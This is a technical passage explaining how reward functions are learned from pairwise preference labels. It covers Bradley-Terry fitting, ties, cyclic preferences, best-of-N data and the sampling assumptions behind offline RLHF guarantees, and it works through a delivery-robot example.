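Each row corresponds to a different assumption about the annotator. If the annotator misjudged every step independently, the noise in the total would grow with the square root of the number of steps, as in the middle row. With averages, a hundred slightly better steps make the annotator no more likely to prefer a trajectory than ten would.

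If all the trajectories have the same length, these choices differ only by a constant factor, which fitting can absorb. When annotators choose the better of two 100-step runs 73% of the time, a model based on sums learns a gap of 0.01 per step. The choice causes problems when something else fixes the scale. A sum-based model fitted to 10-step clips would predict near-certain answers for 100-step runs. A program that generates labels from a simulator's own rewards will also make almost no mistakes on long segments unless someone lowers β.

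Unequal lengths raise a further problem because total and average reward can rank runs differently. Suppose run C avoids the flowers but wastes moves, taking eight to make the delivery. Its return is 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 1 for the four-move run A, so C wins with probability 0.73 if the score is the return. If the score is the average reward per move, both runs get 0.25 and the probability is 0.5. Theoretical work usually avoids the issue by giving every trajectory the same number of steps, as Zhan et al. and Jeon et al. do. In practice, a collector can pad short runs with zero-reward steps, but this assumes that each step saved by finishing early is worth exactly zero.

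### Fitting by maximum likelihood

To fit the model, the learner looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Writing *p_n* for the predicted probability that trajectory 1 wins comparison *n*, it minimises the negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ o^n \log p_n + (1 - o^n) \log(1 - p_n) \Big]$$

A label adds 0.05 to this loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.95, and 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05.

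Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If φ(τ) lists the feature totals of a trajectory and θ the weights, the score is θ·φ(τ) and the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} (o^n - p_n)\big(\phi(\tau^{n,1}) - \phi(\tau^{n,0})\big)$$

Each comparison contributes its prediction error, *o* − *p*, times the difference in features. For a neural network, the gradients of the two scores replace the features.

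To work through one update by hand, we describe each delivery by its number of moves and its number of entries into the flower bed. We leave out the delivery bonus because it is the same for every run and cancels. The learner's initial weights are −1 for each move and 0 for each entry into the flower bed. The customer then prefers B to A, A to C, and B to C. The preference for A over C is mildly surprising because C has the higher return under the customer's true reward function, which gives this answer a probability of 0.27.

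| Trajectories 0 and 1 | Extra moves in 1 | Extra flower entries in 1 | Label | *p* before | Label − *p* | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| A and C | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

The contributions for the move weight are 2 × 0.88, 4 × (−0.02) and 2 × (−0.12), which add up to 1.45. Those for the flower weight are −0.88 and +0.02, which add up to −0.86. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are −0.27 for a move and −0.43 for an entry into the flowers, and the loss falls from 2.27 to 1.62.

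Almost all of the change comes from the comparison of A with B, which the old weights predicted badly. The update fits that answer better by adding a penalty for flowers and reducing the penalty for moves. The smaller penalty for moves makes the other two predictions worse, which later updates would have to correct.

The same arithmetic shows why near-certain predictions are a problem during fitting. If *p* is 0.99995, a label that agrees with the prediction has almost no effect on the fit, while one that disagrees has about 22,000 times as much. A single mistaken label can then outweigh thousands of careful ones. Each label also provides less information about the size of the gap, which weakens the guarantees on estimation error.

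Further updates on these three labels would never converge. The labels are consistent with any weights that make the penalty for trampling the flowers larger than the penalty for two moves but smaller than the penalty for four, and scaling up such weights always makes every label more probable. If each trajectory instead has its own free score, the estimates stay finite only under a condition that Hamilton and colleagues take from Ford, which is that however the trajectories are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Here B never loses, so its score rises without limit. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by capping the size of the weights. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

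The three answers also give the wrong range for the flower penalty, whose true value is five moves. The mild upset caused this error, and only more labels could correct it.

### What the labels cannot determine

Some differences between reward functions leave every predicted probability unchanged, so no number of labels can resolve them.

Adding the same constant to every return does not change the model's predictions, so returns of 4 and 1 give the same prediction as returns of 104 and 101. Researchers fix the constant by convention. Zhu and colleagues make the weights sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. Ren and Xie point out that the constant does not affect which policy is best. However, if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not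 necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

A constant added to every *step* cancels only if the two trajectories are equally long. In the delivery example, adding 1 per move raises run A from 1 to 5 and run B from 4 to 10, so the difference grows from 3 to 5. Labels on pairs of trajectories with different lengths therefore contain information about this constant.

**Reward scale and inverse temperature.** The probability depends only on the inverse temperature β multiplied by the difference in returns. A difference of 3 with β = 1 gives the same label probabilities as a difference of 300 with β = 0.01, so we can't tell from the labels whether an annotator has strong preferences but answers carelessly or has mild preferences and answers carefully. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which amounts to measuring reward in units of the annotator's noise.

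The scale of the learned reward matters when training language models, because the usual objective is to maximise that reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The scale does not affect an agent that only maximises reward.

**How the return divides among the steps.** Suppose the delivery reward is changed to add 2 for each move that brings the robot closer to the door and subtract 2 for each move that takes it further away. Every delivery starts four moves from the door and ends at it, so every run gains 8. Run A's return rises from 1 to 9 and run B's from 4 to 12, so the difference is still 3. The same holds if each cell is given any value and each move earns a bonus equal to the value of the cell it enters minus the value of the cell it leaves, because the total bonus depends only on where the run starts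 and ends.

Labels on clips can distinguish these reward functions, unlike labels on complete deliveries. Over the first two moves, the partial returns are −7 for run A and −2 for run B without the bonus, and −3 and −2 with it. The bonus therefore shrinks the difference from 5 to 1 and lowers the probability of preferring B's clip from 0.99 to 0.73. If an annotator judges clips partly by visible progress towards the door, the learner will fit a different reward function to those labels than to the same person's labels on complete deliveries.

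### Coding ties

Some pairs are hard to rank. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a public dataset of chatbot responses. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average difference between their scores across ten reward models is 0.0027, but one is still labelled as preferred in the dataset.

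When annotators can declare a tie, one option is to set the label to 0.5, as Christiano and colleagues did. The prediction error becomes 0.5 − *p*, so each tie pulls the two scores together. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), chatbot rankings have used the same coding, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that half-wins violate the model's statistical assumptions but can work well when only the strengths matter, not the probabilities.

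Another option is to drop ties, which assumes that the remaining answers still follow the Bradley-Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of the language model Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses.

A third option gives ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that annotators cannot perceive differences below a threshold α. With *d* for the difference in scores, trajectory 1 wins with probability σ(*d* − α), trajectory 0 wins with probability σ(−*d* − α), and the rest are ties. Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

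$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues choose α = 1.10 and ν = 1, so that equally good options tie half the time. The table applies these values to a pair whose true difference is 2, and then shows the difference that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate from unlimited answers to that pair.

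| | Rao-Kupper annotator | Davidson annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Better trajectory wins | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Tie | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Worse trajectory wins | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Estimate with ties dropped | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Estimate with ties coded 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties is harmless if the annotator's answers follow the Davidson model, because the odds of preferring one trajectory over the other are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers follow the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the estimated difference between the trajectories. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the remaining answers then no longer follow a logistic curve. Coding ties as 0.5 shrinks the estimated difference under both models but keeps the trajectories in the right order.

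The shrinkage can also occur in datasets without a tie button. If annotators who see no difference pick at random, half of the would-be ties go to each side, as with 0.5 coding. Liu and colleagues derive the resulting error for Rao-Kupper annotators. The error always pulls the estimate towards zero, by at most 0.51 for the threshold used here.

Experiments on tie models have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding near-tied pairs with a nominal winner made translations and summaries worse, but adding the same pairs as explicit ties, under either tie model, did not. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than dropping ties or counting them as wins or half-wins for both sides. Chen and colleagues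 identified near-ties with automatic scores, and the other paper compared the performance of algorithms, so neither experiment used ties declared by people.

If the dataset keeps ties, researchers can try every way of coding them later. They can't recover ties that were deleted, or tell which answers were random if annotators had no tie button.

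## What does the fitted model recover when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false?

Maximum likelihood gives every trajectory a score even if no set of scores could have produced the labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what such scores mean in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They start from the recorded comparisons and assume nothing about how annotators decide.

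### When a score exists

Pukdee and colleagues write each record as a context *x* (a start state or a prompt, for example), a winner and a loser. Let *P*(*x*, τ, τ′) be the probability that a record has context *x*, winner τ and loser τ′. The *conditional preference distribution* is then

$$\omega(\tau \succ \tau' \mid x) = \frac{P(x, \tau, \tau')}{P(x, \tau, \tau') + P(x, \tau', \tau)}$$

This is the fraction of records comparing these two trajectories in which τ wins. If B beats A in 4% of all records and A beats B in 1%, the probability of preferring B is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the collector had shown the pair half as often.

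A Bradley-Terry score reproduces these probabilities exactly if and only if some positive function *h* satisfies

$$\frac{P(x, \tau, \tau')}{P(x, \tau', \tau)} = \frac{h(x, \tau)}{h(x, \tau')}$$

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that τ beats τ′, and the score is log *h*. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an equivalent test: the log-odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If the comparisons form no loops, they pass this test whatever the annotators answer, so such a dataset can't reveal that the assumption is false.

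A score always exists when winners and losers are drawn independently given the context. It is the log of the ratio between a response's probability of being drawn as a winner and its probability of being drawn as a loser. Suppose a strong language model writes all the winning responses to a prompt and a weak one writes all the losing responses. If the strong model produces a response 6% of the time and the weak model produces it 2% of the time, its score is log(6/2), or about 1.1. No person judged these responses, so the existence of a score doesn't show that it measures what people value.

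This independence is sufficient for a score to exist, but not necessary. In a dataset with only two trajectories, the winner determines the loser, yet a score always fits. The theorem has a weaker converse. If a score exists, then some other distribution of records has the same preference probabilities and makes winners and losers independent.

Independence between the winner and loser within a record is different from independence between records, and either can hold without the other. For example, if someone draws a new prompt for every record but makes each winner by correcting the loser's mistakes, the records are independent but the winner and loser in each record are not. Pukdee and colleagues give this kind of editing as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data.

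### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

To see what fitting does when no score exists, group the records by pair, ignoring who won. The average loss on a pair is the unavoidable randomness of its labels plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probability. Only the penalty depends on the scores, so the expected loss is

$$L(r) = C + Z \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{\tau,\tau'\}) \sim \tilde{P}} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(\tau \succ \tau' \mid x) \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,\tau) - r(x,\tau'))\big) \Big]$$

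where *C* and *Z* are constants and *P̃* is the comparison distribution. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the true one and grows as they move apart. With unlimited data, fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences. Pairs that annotators see often count more in this average, and pairs that they never see don't count at all.

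An annotator compares three new trajectories, again called A, B and C, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the collector shows the three pairs equally often, every trajectory wins half its comparisons and the fitted scores are all equal, as if the annotator were indifferent. If the collector never shows A with C, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly. Each gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the model puts A 1.69 above C and predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, although the annotator prefers A to C only 30% of the time.

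| How often A meets C, compared with each other pair | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half as often | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A tenth as often | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| *True probability* | *0.70* | *0.30* |

If the comparison of A with B were left out instead, B would come first, and if the comparison of B with C were left out, C would, so the choice of pairs alone determines which trajectory the learner ranks first.

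Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation. They altered the preferences so that no score could fit them, but kept the nearest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 records, the learned scores were close to that model under both sets of preferences. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points under the original preferences and 6.6 under the altered ones.

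### Margin and connectivity

Even if a true score exists, the learner has to estimate it from a limited number of labels. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how many it needs. The *margin* is the difference in true score between two trajectories. A large margin makes their order easier to get right because a moderate estimation error can't reverse it. *Connectivity* describes how well the compared pairs constrain the scores that matter at test time:

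$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f - g)}$$

Here *f* and *g* are candidate score functions, Δ*f* is the difference in *f* between the two trajectories in a pair, and *Q* is the test distribution. The variance is taken within each context. Connectivity is low if two candidates can nearly agree on the compared pairs but still disagree on the test trajectories.

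For three equally important trajectories with a free score each, λ is 3 if the collector shows all three pairs equally often. It falls to 1.5 if the collector shows only A with B and B with C, and to 0 if C never appears. The accuracy of the learned order has a lower bound for every threshold *k*:

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr(|\text{margin}| \ge k) - \frac{D \cdot \mathrm{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}$$

where *D* is a constant and Comp shrinks with more records and grows with the flexibility of the model.

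*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for individual pairs. Part of the bound depends on the *effective resistance* between two items, which is calculated by treating each comparison as an electrical resistor between the items compared. For a fixed number of labels, dropping the A–C pair doubles the resistance between A and C, because the only remaining route is through B.

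Pukdee and colleagues ran their simulations with 16 items. When they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, accuracy rose, mostly when there were few records. When they made the losers very easy or very hard to beat, connectivity fell. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and could still be poor when it was high. Choosing the losers to raise connectivity helped only if the margins were already large.

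They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

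SHP has the smallest margin but did better than two datasets with larger margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. The comparison covers only four datasets, and the test labels came from another reward model, not from people.

### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often sample *N* responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this method, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

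Such a judge always prefers the better trajectory, so every preference probability is 0 or 1. No finite scores fit these probabilities, just as none fit the three delivery labels.

The result changes if the collector draws the loser separately from the same source. This new response is better than the supposed winner once in every *N* + 1 records, and these reversals make the scores finite. (The best-of-N paper calls the independence of winner and loser exactly the condition for a Bradley-Terry score, but the earlier theorem makes it only a sufficient one.) If the source can produce many different responses, one that beats a fraction *u* of them gets a score of about (*N* − 1) log *u*, plus a constant. If the loser is instead the worst of a second, separate batch of *N*, the score becomes (*N* − 1) log(*u*/(1 − *u*)). For *N* = 4, the gaps are:

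| Responses compared | Loser is a new response | Loser is the worst of a new batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 50th percentiles | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 50th and 90th percentiles | 1.8 | 6.6 |

Both methods recover the right order, but the gaps between scores depend on how the collector built the pairs. A response's score depends only on its percentile, not on how much better than the median the judge finds it. When the losing response is chosen at random or is the worst one, as is usual, a model with bounded scores approaches the corresponding independent version as *N* grows.

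A larger *N* widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because the comparisons increasingly involve only extreme responses. In simulations with 8,192 records or more, *N* = 2 matched or beat larger values, and it beat *N* = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 records with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 records with *N* = 2, which needed half as many generated responses.

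Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce. They estimate that finding the best of *N* takes at most log₂ *N* comparisons, or 4 for 16 responses. But 4 is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament of 16, which takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 records would then take 30,720 comparisons. Their advice holds if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they may with images, but probably not if they have to watch 16 long trajectories.

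### How often human preferences form cycles

A cycle in single labels is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. If three trajectories are equally good and the annotator labels each pair once at random, the labels form a cycle 25% of the time, even though the model holds exactly. For the 70% cycle above, which violates the model, they form a cycle only 37% of the time. Distinguishing the two cases takes many labels on the same pairs.

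*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) tests a weaker condition that the Bradley-Terry model implies. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Toyoda cites violations in psychology and e-sports. Researchers usually assume that the condition holds and look for evidence against it, so a dataset can pass simply because it is small. Toyoda instead assumes a violation and requires evidence to reject it. The simulations use 100 to 900 labels per pair, while the robot-arm data of Lyu and colleagues average about ten.

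Cycles can reflect real preferences. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) notes that one person who uses several criteria can have cyclic preferences. Suppose a customer compares three deliveries, A, B and C, and ranks them, best first, A, B, C for speed; B, C, A for quietness; and C, A, B for care with the flowers. If the customer prefers whichever delivery in a pair is better on two of the three criteria, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooling annotators who differ can also create a cycle, even when each person's preferences are transitive, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows with an example of three people.

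Xing measured cycles in 15,001 human votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. The votes pool many users and prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how often one person's preferences are cyclic.

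Two papers report violation rates for individual judges, but the judges are language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates on long answers ranging from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model.

### Models without a score

A *general preference model* assigns a preference probability to each pair directly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. Such a model can represent the 70% cycle exactly.

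In that cycle, each trajectory loses to one of the others 70% of the time, so none is best. The learner instead searches for a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle, this policy picks A, B and C with equal probability. Wu and colleagues add the usual penalty for moving away from a starting policy.

General models have many more quantities to estimate. For 100 trajectories, a Bradley-Terry model with free scores has 99 differences to learn, while an unrestricted table has 4,950 probabilities and gives no prediction for a pair without labels. A neural network can generalise to unlabelled pairs, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that the computation early pairwise models need to rank candidates grows with the square of the number of candidates. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, whereas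 scoring each response with a reward model takes 16.

Learning without the Bradley-Terry assumption may, in theory, require fewer labels than researchers had thought. For offline data, earlier guarantees required four times as many labels to halve the error. Wu and colleagues prove that twice as many are enough, the same rate as for the Bradley-Terry model, if the learner's candidate models include the true one.

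So far there is little evidence that the extra flexibility of general preference models helps with human votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared several preference models on held-out votes from Chatbot Arena. A general preference model reduced the average loss by at most about 0.02% and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models that were absent from its training data. The cyclic test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which proposes a general model, don't show whether it helps with human votes, because the team constructed the cycles by switching between rating criteria.

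### When the order is still right

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends scores by arguing that a reward model has to rank responses correctly but doesn't have to predict how often people will prefer one to another. For example, someone who generates ten responses and keeps the best needs only their order.

The fitted Bradley-Terry model often ranks trajectories correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. If each trajectory's score is fitted freely and annotators see all pairs equally often, the best fit matches each trajectory's predicted number of wins to its actual number. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the model ranks trajectories by their average win rate. According to *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015),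 this is the true order under *strong stochastic transitivity*, meaning that whenever A is better than B, A beats every third trajectory at least as often as B does. Models with any increasing link function satisfy this condition, not just those with the logistic one.

The weaker condition that Toyoda tests does not guarantee that the fitted model gives the correct ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because the difference between B and C is easier to notice. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

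In practice, the fitted model's ranking seems to be more reliable than its win probabilities. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes and found that comparisons between related models were more one-sided than their scores implied. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the overall ranking, largely because about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. Developers who want to know how often a new version beats the old one should therefore collect direct comparisons. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found a similar pattern in games. The results do not follow a fixed Bradley-Terry model, yet Elo ratings, which are updated after each game, often predicted them better than more complex systems did.

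A correct ranking of trajectories can still produce a wrong ranking of policies. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a policy that scores 1 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the rest, and another that always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first policy wins 70% of comparisons between single runs, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts it first no matter how many runs are compared. But its average score is 0.70, lower than the other policy's 0.85. Choosing between policies with uncertain results requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another, not just which is better.

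## What does the i.i.d. assumption say, and what does it buy?

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is right, a learner sees labels on only a sample of pairs and has to choose a policy whose trajectories may not appear in that sample. Theorists who prove that this can work usually assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*). For comparisons of trajectories, this assumption can cover four separate claims, and the proofs use them at different points.

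### Four claims in one phrase

*Independence between records* means that the trajectories and label in one record give no information about those in any other. This assumption fails, for example, if a collector enters every record twice.

*Identical distribution* means that every record is drawn from the same probability distribution. Suppose a customer labels 100 pairs of runs by an old version of the delivery robot and then 100 pairs by a new version. The records can be independent, but they come from two distributions. If the collector instead tosses a coin before each record to decide which version to film, every record comes from the same mixture of the two, and the data are i.i.d.

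*Independence within a pair* concerns the two trajectories in one record. If the collector picks a new address for each record and films two runs to it, the two runs are dependent, because both will tend to be long or both short, but the records are still i.i.d.

*Independence of the labels given the trajectories* means that once we know which trajectories the annotator compared, each label is a separate random draw. This fails if the annotator misreads the instructions one day and reverses every answer that day, even if the collector drew every pair at random.

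The i.i.d. assumption does not apply to the steps inside a trajectory, which always depend on each other. For example, a robot in the second cell at one moment must be in that cell or a neighbouring one at the next. This dependence doesn't invalidate the proofs, because they treat a whole trajectory as a single draw from a distribution over complete runs. The sample size is therefore the number of pairs, so 200 pairs of 50-step runs count as 200 samples even though they contain 20,000 steps.

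### How three papers draw their pairs

Zhan and colleagues draw trajectory 0 from a distribution μ₀ and, independently, trajectory 1 from a distribution μ₁. The two distributions can differ, so trajectory 0 could come from a person and trajectory 1 from a machine. Each can be any distribution over complete trajectories, not just one produced by running a single policy.

Ren and Xie draw both trajectories by running one behaviour policy μ twice from a fixed start state. The policy is *Markov*, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state and step. The 2*n* individual trajectories in *n* pairs are then also i.i.d., and the learner can use them without their labels to estimate how actions lead to later states.

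Zhu and colleagues draw a start state, then run one policy from it to get trajectory 0 and a possibly different policy from the same state to get trajectory 1. The two trajectories are therefore independent only given that state.

The basic error bound of Zhu and colleagues doesn't depend on how anyone drew the pairs. It treats the observed pairs as fixed and only the labels as random, an approach that statisticians call a *fixed design*. The collector can follow any schedule that doesn't depend on the answers. For rewards that are weighted sums of *d* features, their result for trajectories has the form

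$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

Here θ* is the vector of true weights, θ̂ is its estimate, *x_i* is the difference in feature totals between the two trajectories in pair *i*, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated difference in return over the pairs the annotator saw.

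That average can be low even when the errors on other pairs are large. Suppose the customer only ever compares runs B and C, both of which avoid the flower bed. With enough labels, the learner will predict these comparisons well, but its estimate of the flower penalty can be anything.

### From labels to a policy

Zhan and colleagues propose FREEHAND, an algorithm that fits reward functions to the labels and then plans cautiously. They first analyse it for a learner that already knows how the environment responds to actions. The table shows where their argument uses each assumption.

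| Step | Assumptions about sampling |
|---|---|
| Fit a reward function by maximum likelihood | Labels are independent given the trajectories |
| Keep every reward function that fits almost as well | Labels are independent given the trajectories |
| Extend the error bound from observed pairs to new ones | Records are independent and share one distribution |
| Plan against the least favourable reward function | None beyond those above, but the data must cover the target policy |
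| Measure coverage by how often whole trajectories occur | The two trajectories in a pair are independent |

Maximum likelihood estimation multiplies together one probability for each label, which is correct only if the labels are independent given the trajectories. Fitting the reward function doesn't require knowing μ₀ or μ₁, because the chance of drawing a particular pair is the same under every candidate reward function and so doesn't affect which one fits best.

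The best-fitting reward function is rarely exactly right, so FREEHAND keeps a confidence set of all the candidates whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the highest. The margin must be wide enough that the set almost always contains the true reward function.

Suppose a rival reward function implies that the customer is indifferent between runs A and B, but they actually choose B 95% of the time. Each label for B multiplies the rival's likelihood relative to the true reward function by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, and each label for A multiplies it by 0.5/0.05 = 10. The average factor is 0.95 × (0.5/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.5/0.05) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It is 1 for every rival and every pair, because the rival's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1.

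If the labels are independent, we can multiply these averages, so the average is still 1 after any number of labels. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the chance that any of 1,000 rivals reaches 20,000 is also at most 5%. Setting ζ to log 20,000, or about 9.9, keeps the true reward function in the set at least 95% of the time. For infinite families of reward functions, Zhan and colleagues replace the number of rivals with the number of small brackets needed to enclose the whole family.

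With finitely many rivals, the margin stays the same as labels accumulate, while bad rivals fall further behind. The indifferent rival loses 0.49 in log-likelihood on average each time the customer compares A with B, so it should drop out of the set after about 20 such comparisons.

Duplicated labels would break this protection. If the dataset contained every answer twice, each ratio would be squared, and its average for this rival would be 5.3 instead of 1. Zhan and colleagues assume i.i.d. records to justify the multiplication, but the averages are over labels alone, so the same calculation works for a fixed list of pairs.

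**From observed pairs to new pairs.** The next step bounds the error of every reward function *r* left in the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\Big[\big|(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))-(r^*(\tau^1)-r^*(\tau^0))\big|^2\Big] \le \frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}$$

where *r\** is the true reward function, *c* is a constant, 𝒩 is the number of brackets and *N* is the number of records. The average on the left runs over new pairs from the same source, including pairs that no annotator has compared. This is why the step needs independent records from one distribution. In a dataset that mixes the robot's old and new versions equally, the bound applies to the mixture, and the mean squared error on the new version alone could be twice as large.

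The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible differences in return. We can estimate choice probabilities from the labels, but a small error in probability can mean a large error in return where the link function is nearly flat. The slope of the logistic function at *x* is σ(*x*)(1 − σ(*x*)), which is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 only moves it from 0.993 to 0.998.

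If returns can differ by up to 5, κ is about 150, compared with 4 if they hardly differ. The number of labels that the bound requires grows with κ², so it is about 1,400 times larger in the first case. The bound assumes the worst slope for every pair, so a dataset made mostly of close comparisons may need far fewer labels.

**Cautious planning.** FREEHAND then picks the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big)$$

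where *J*(π; *r*) is the expected return of policy π under *r*, 𝓡(𝓓) is the confidence set and μ_ref is a reference distribution of trajectories. The algorithm subtracts the value of the reference because comparisons determine only differences in return.

Suppose the customer has compared only runs A and B, and the robot could also take a new route, D, through a cell that no run has entered. One reward function in the set gives D a return of 6, and another, which treats the cell as a pond, gives it −20. Both give A a return of 1 and B a return of 4. With A as the reference, B is 3 better under both functions, while D is either 5 better or 21 worse, so FREEHAND picks B. Both functions fit the labels equally well, so a learner that relied on a single best-fitting function might pick D.

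Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many labels the learner has. In their four-action problem, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of labels above one. With a cautious version of the estimate, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The guarantee for FREEHAND follows from the confidence set. If the true reward function is in the set, no policy's worst-case score is higher than its true score. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case score, so it can fall short of a target policy π_tar only by the amount that caution undervalues the target. This gives

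$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}$$

where *C_r* measures how poorly the data cover the target. Four times as many labels halve the error, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. If the reference is the behaviour that produced trajectory 1, the learned policy is also at least as good as that behaviour on average, whenever the true reward function is in the set.

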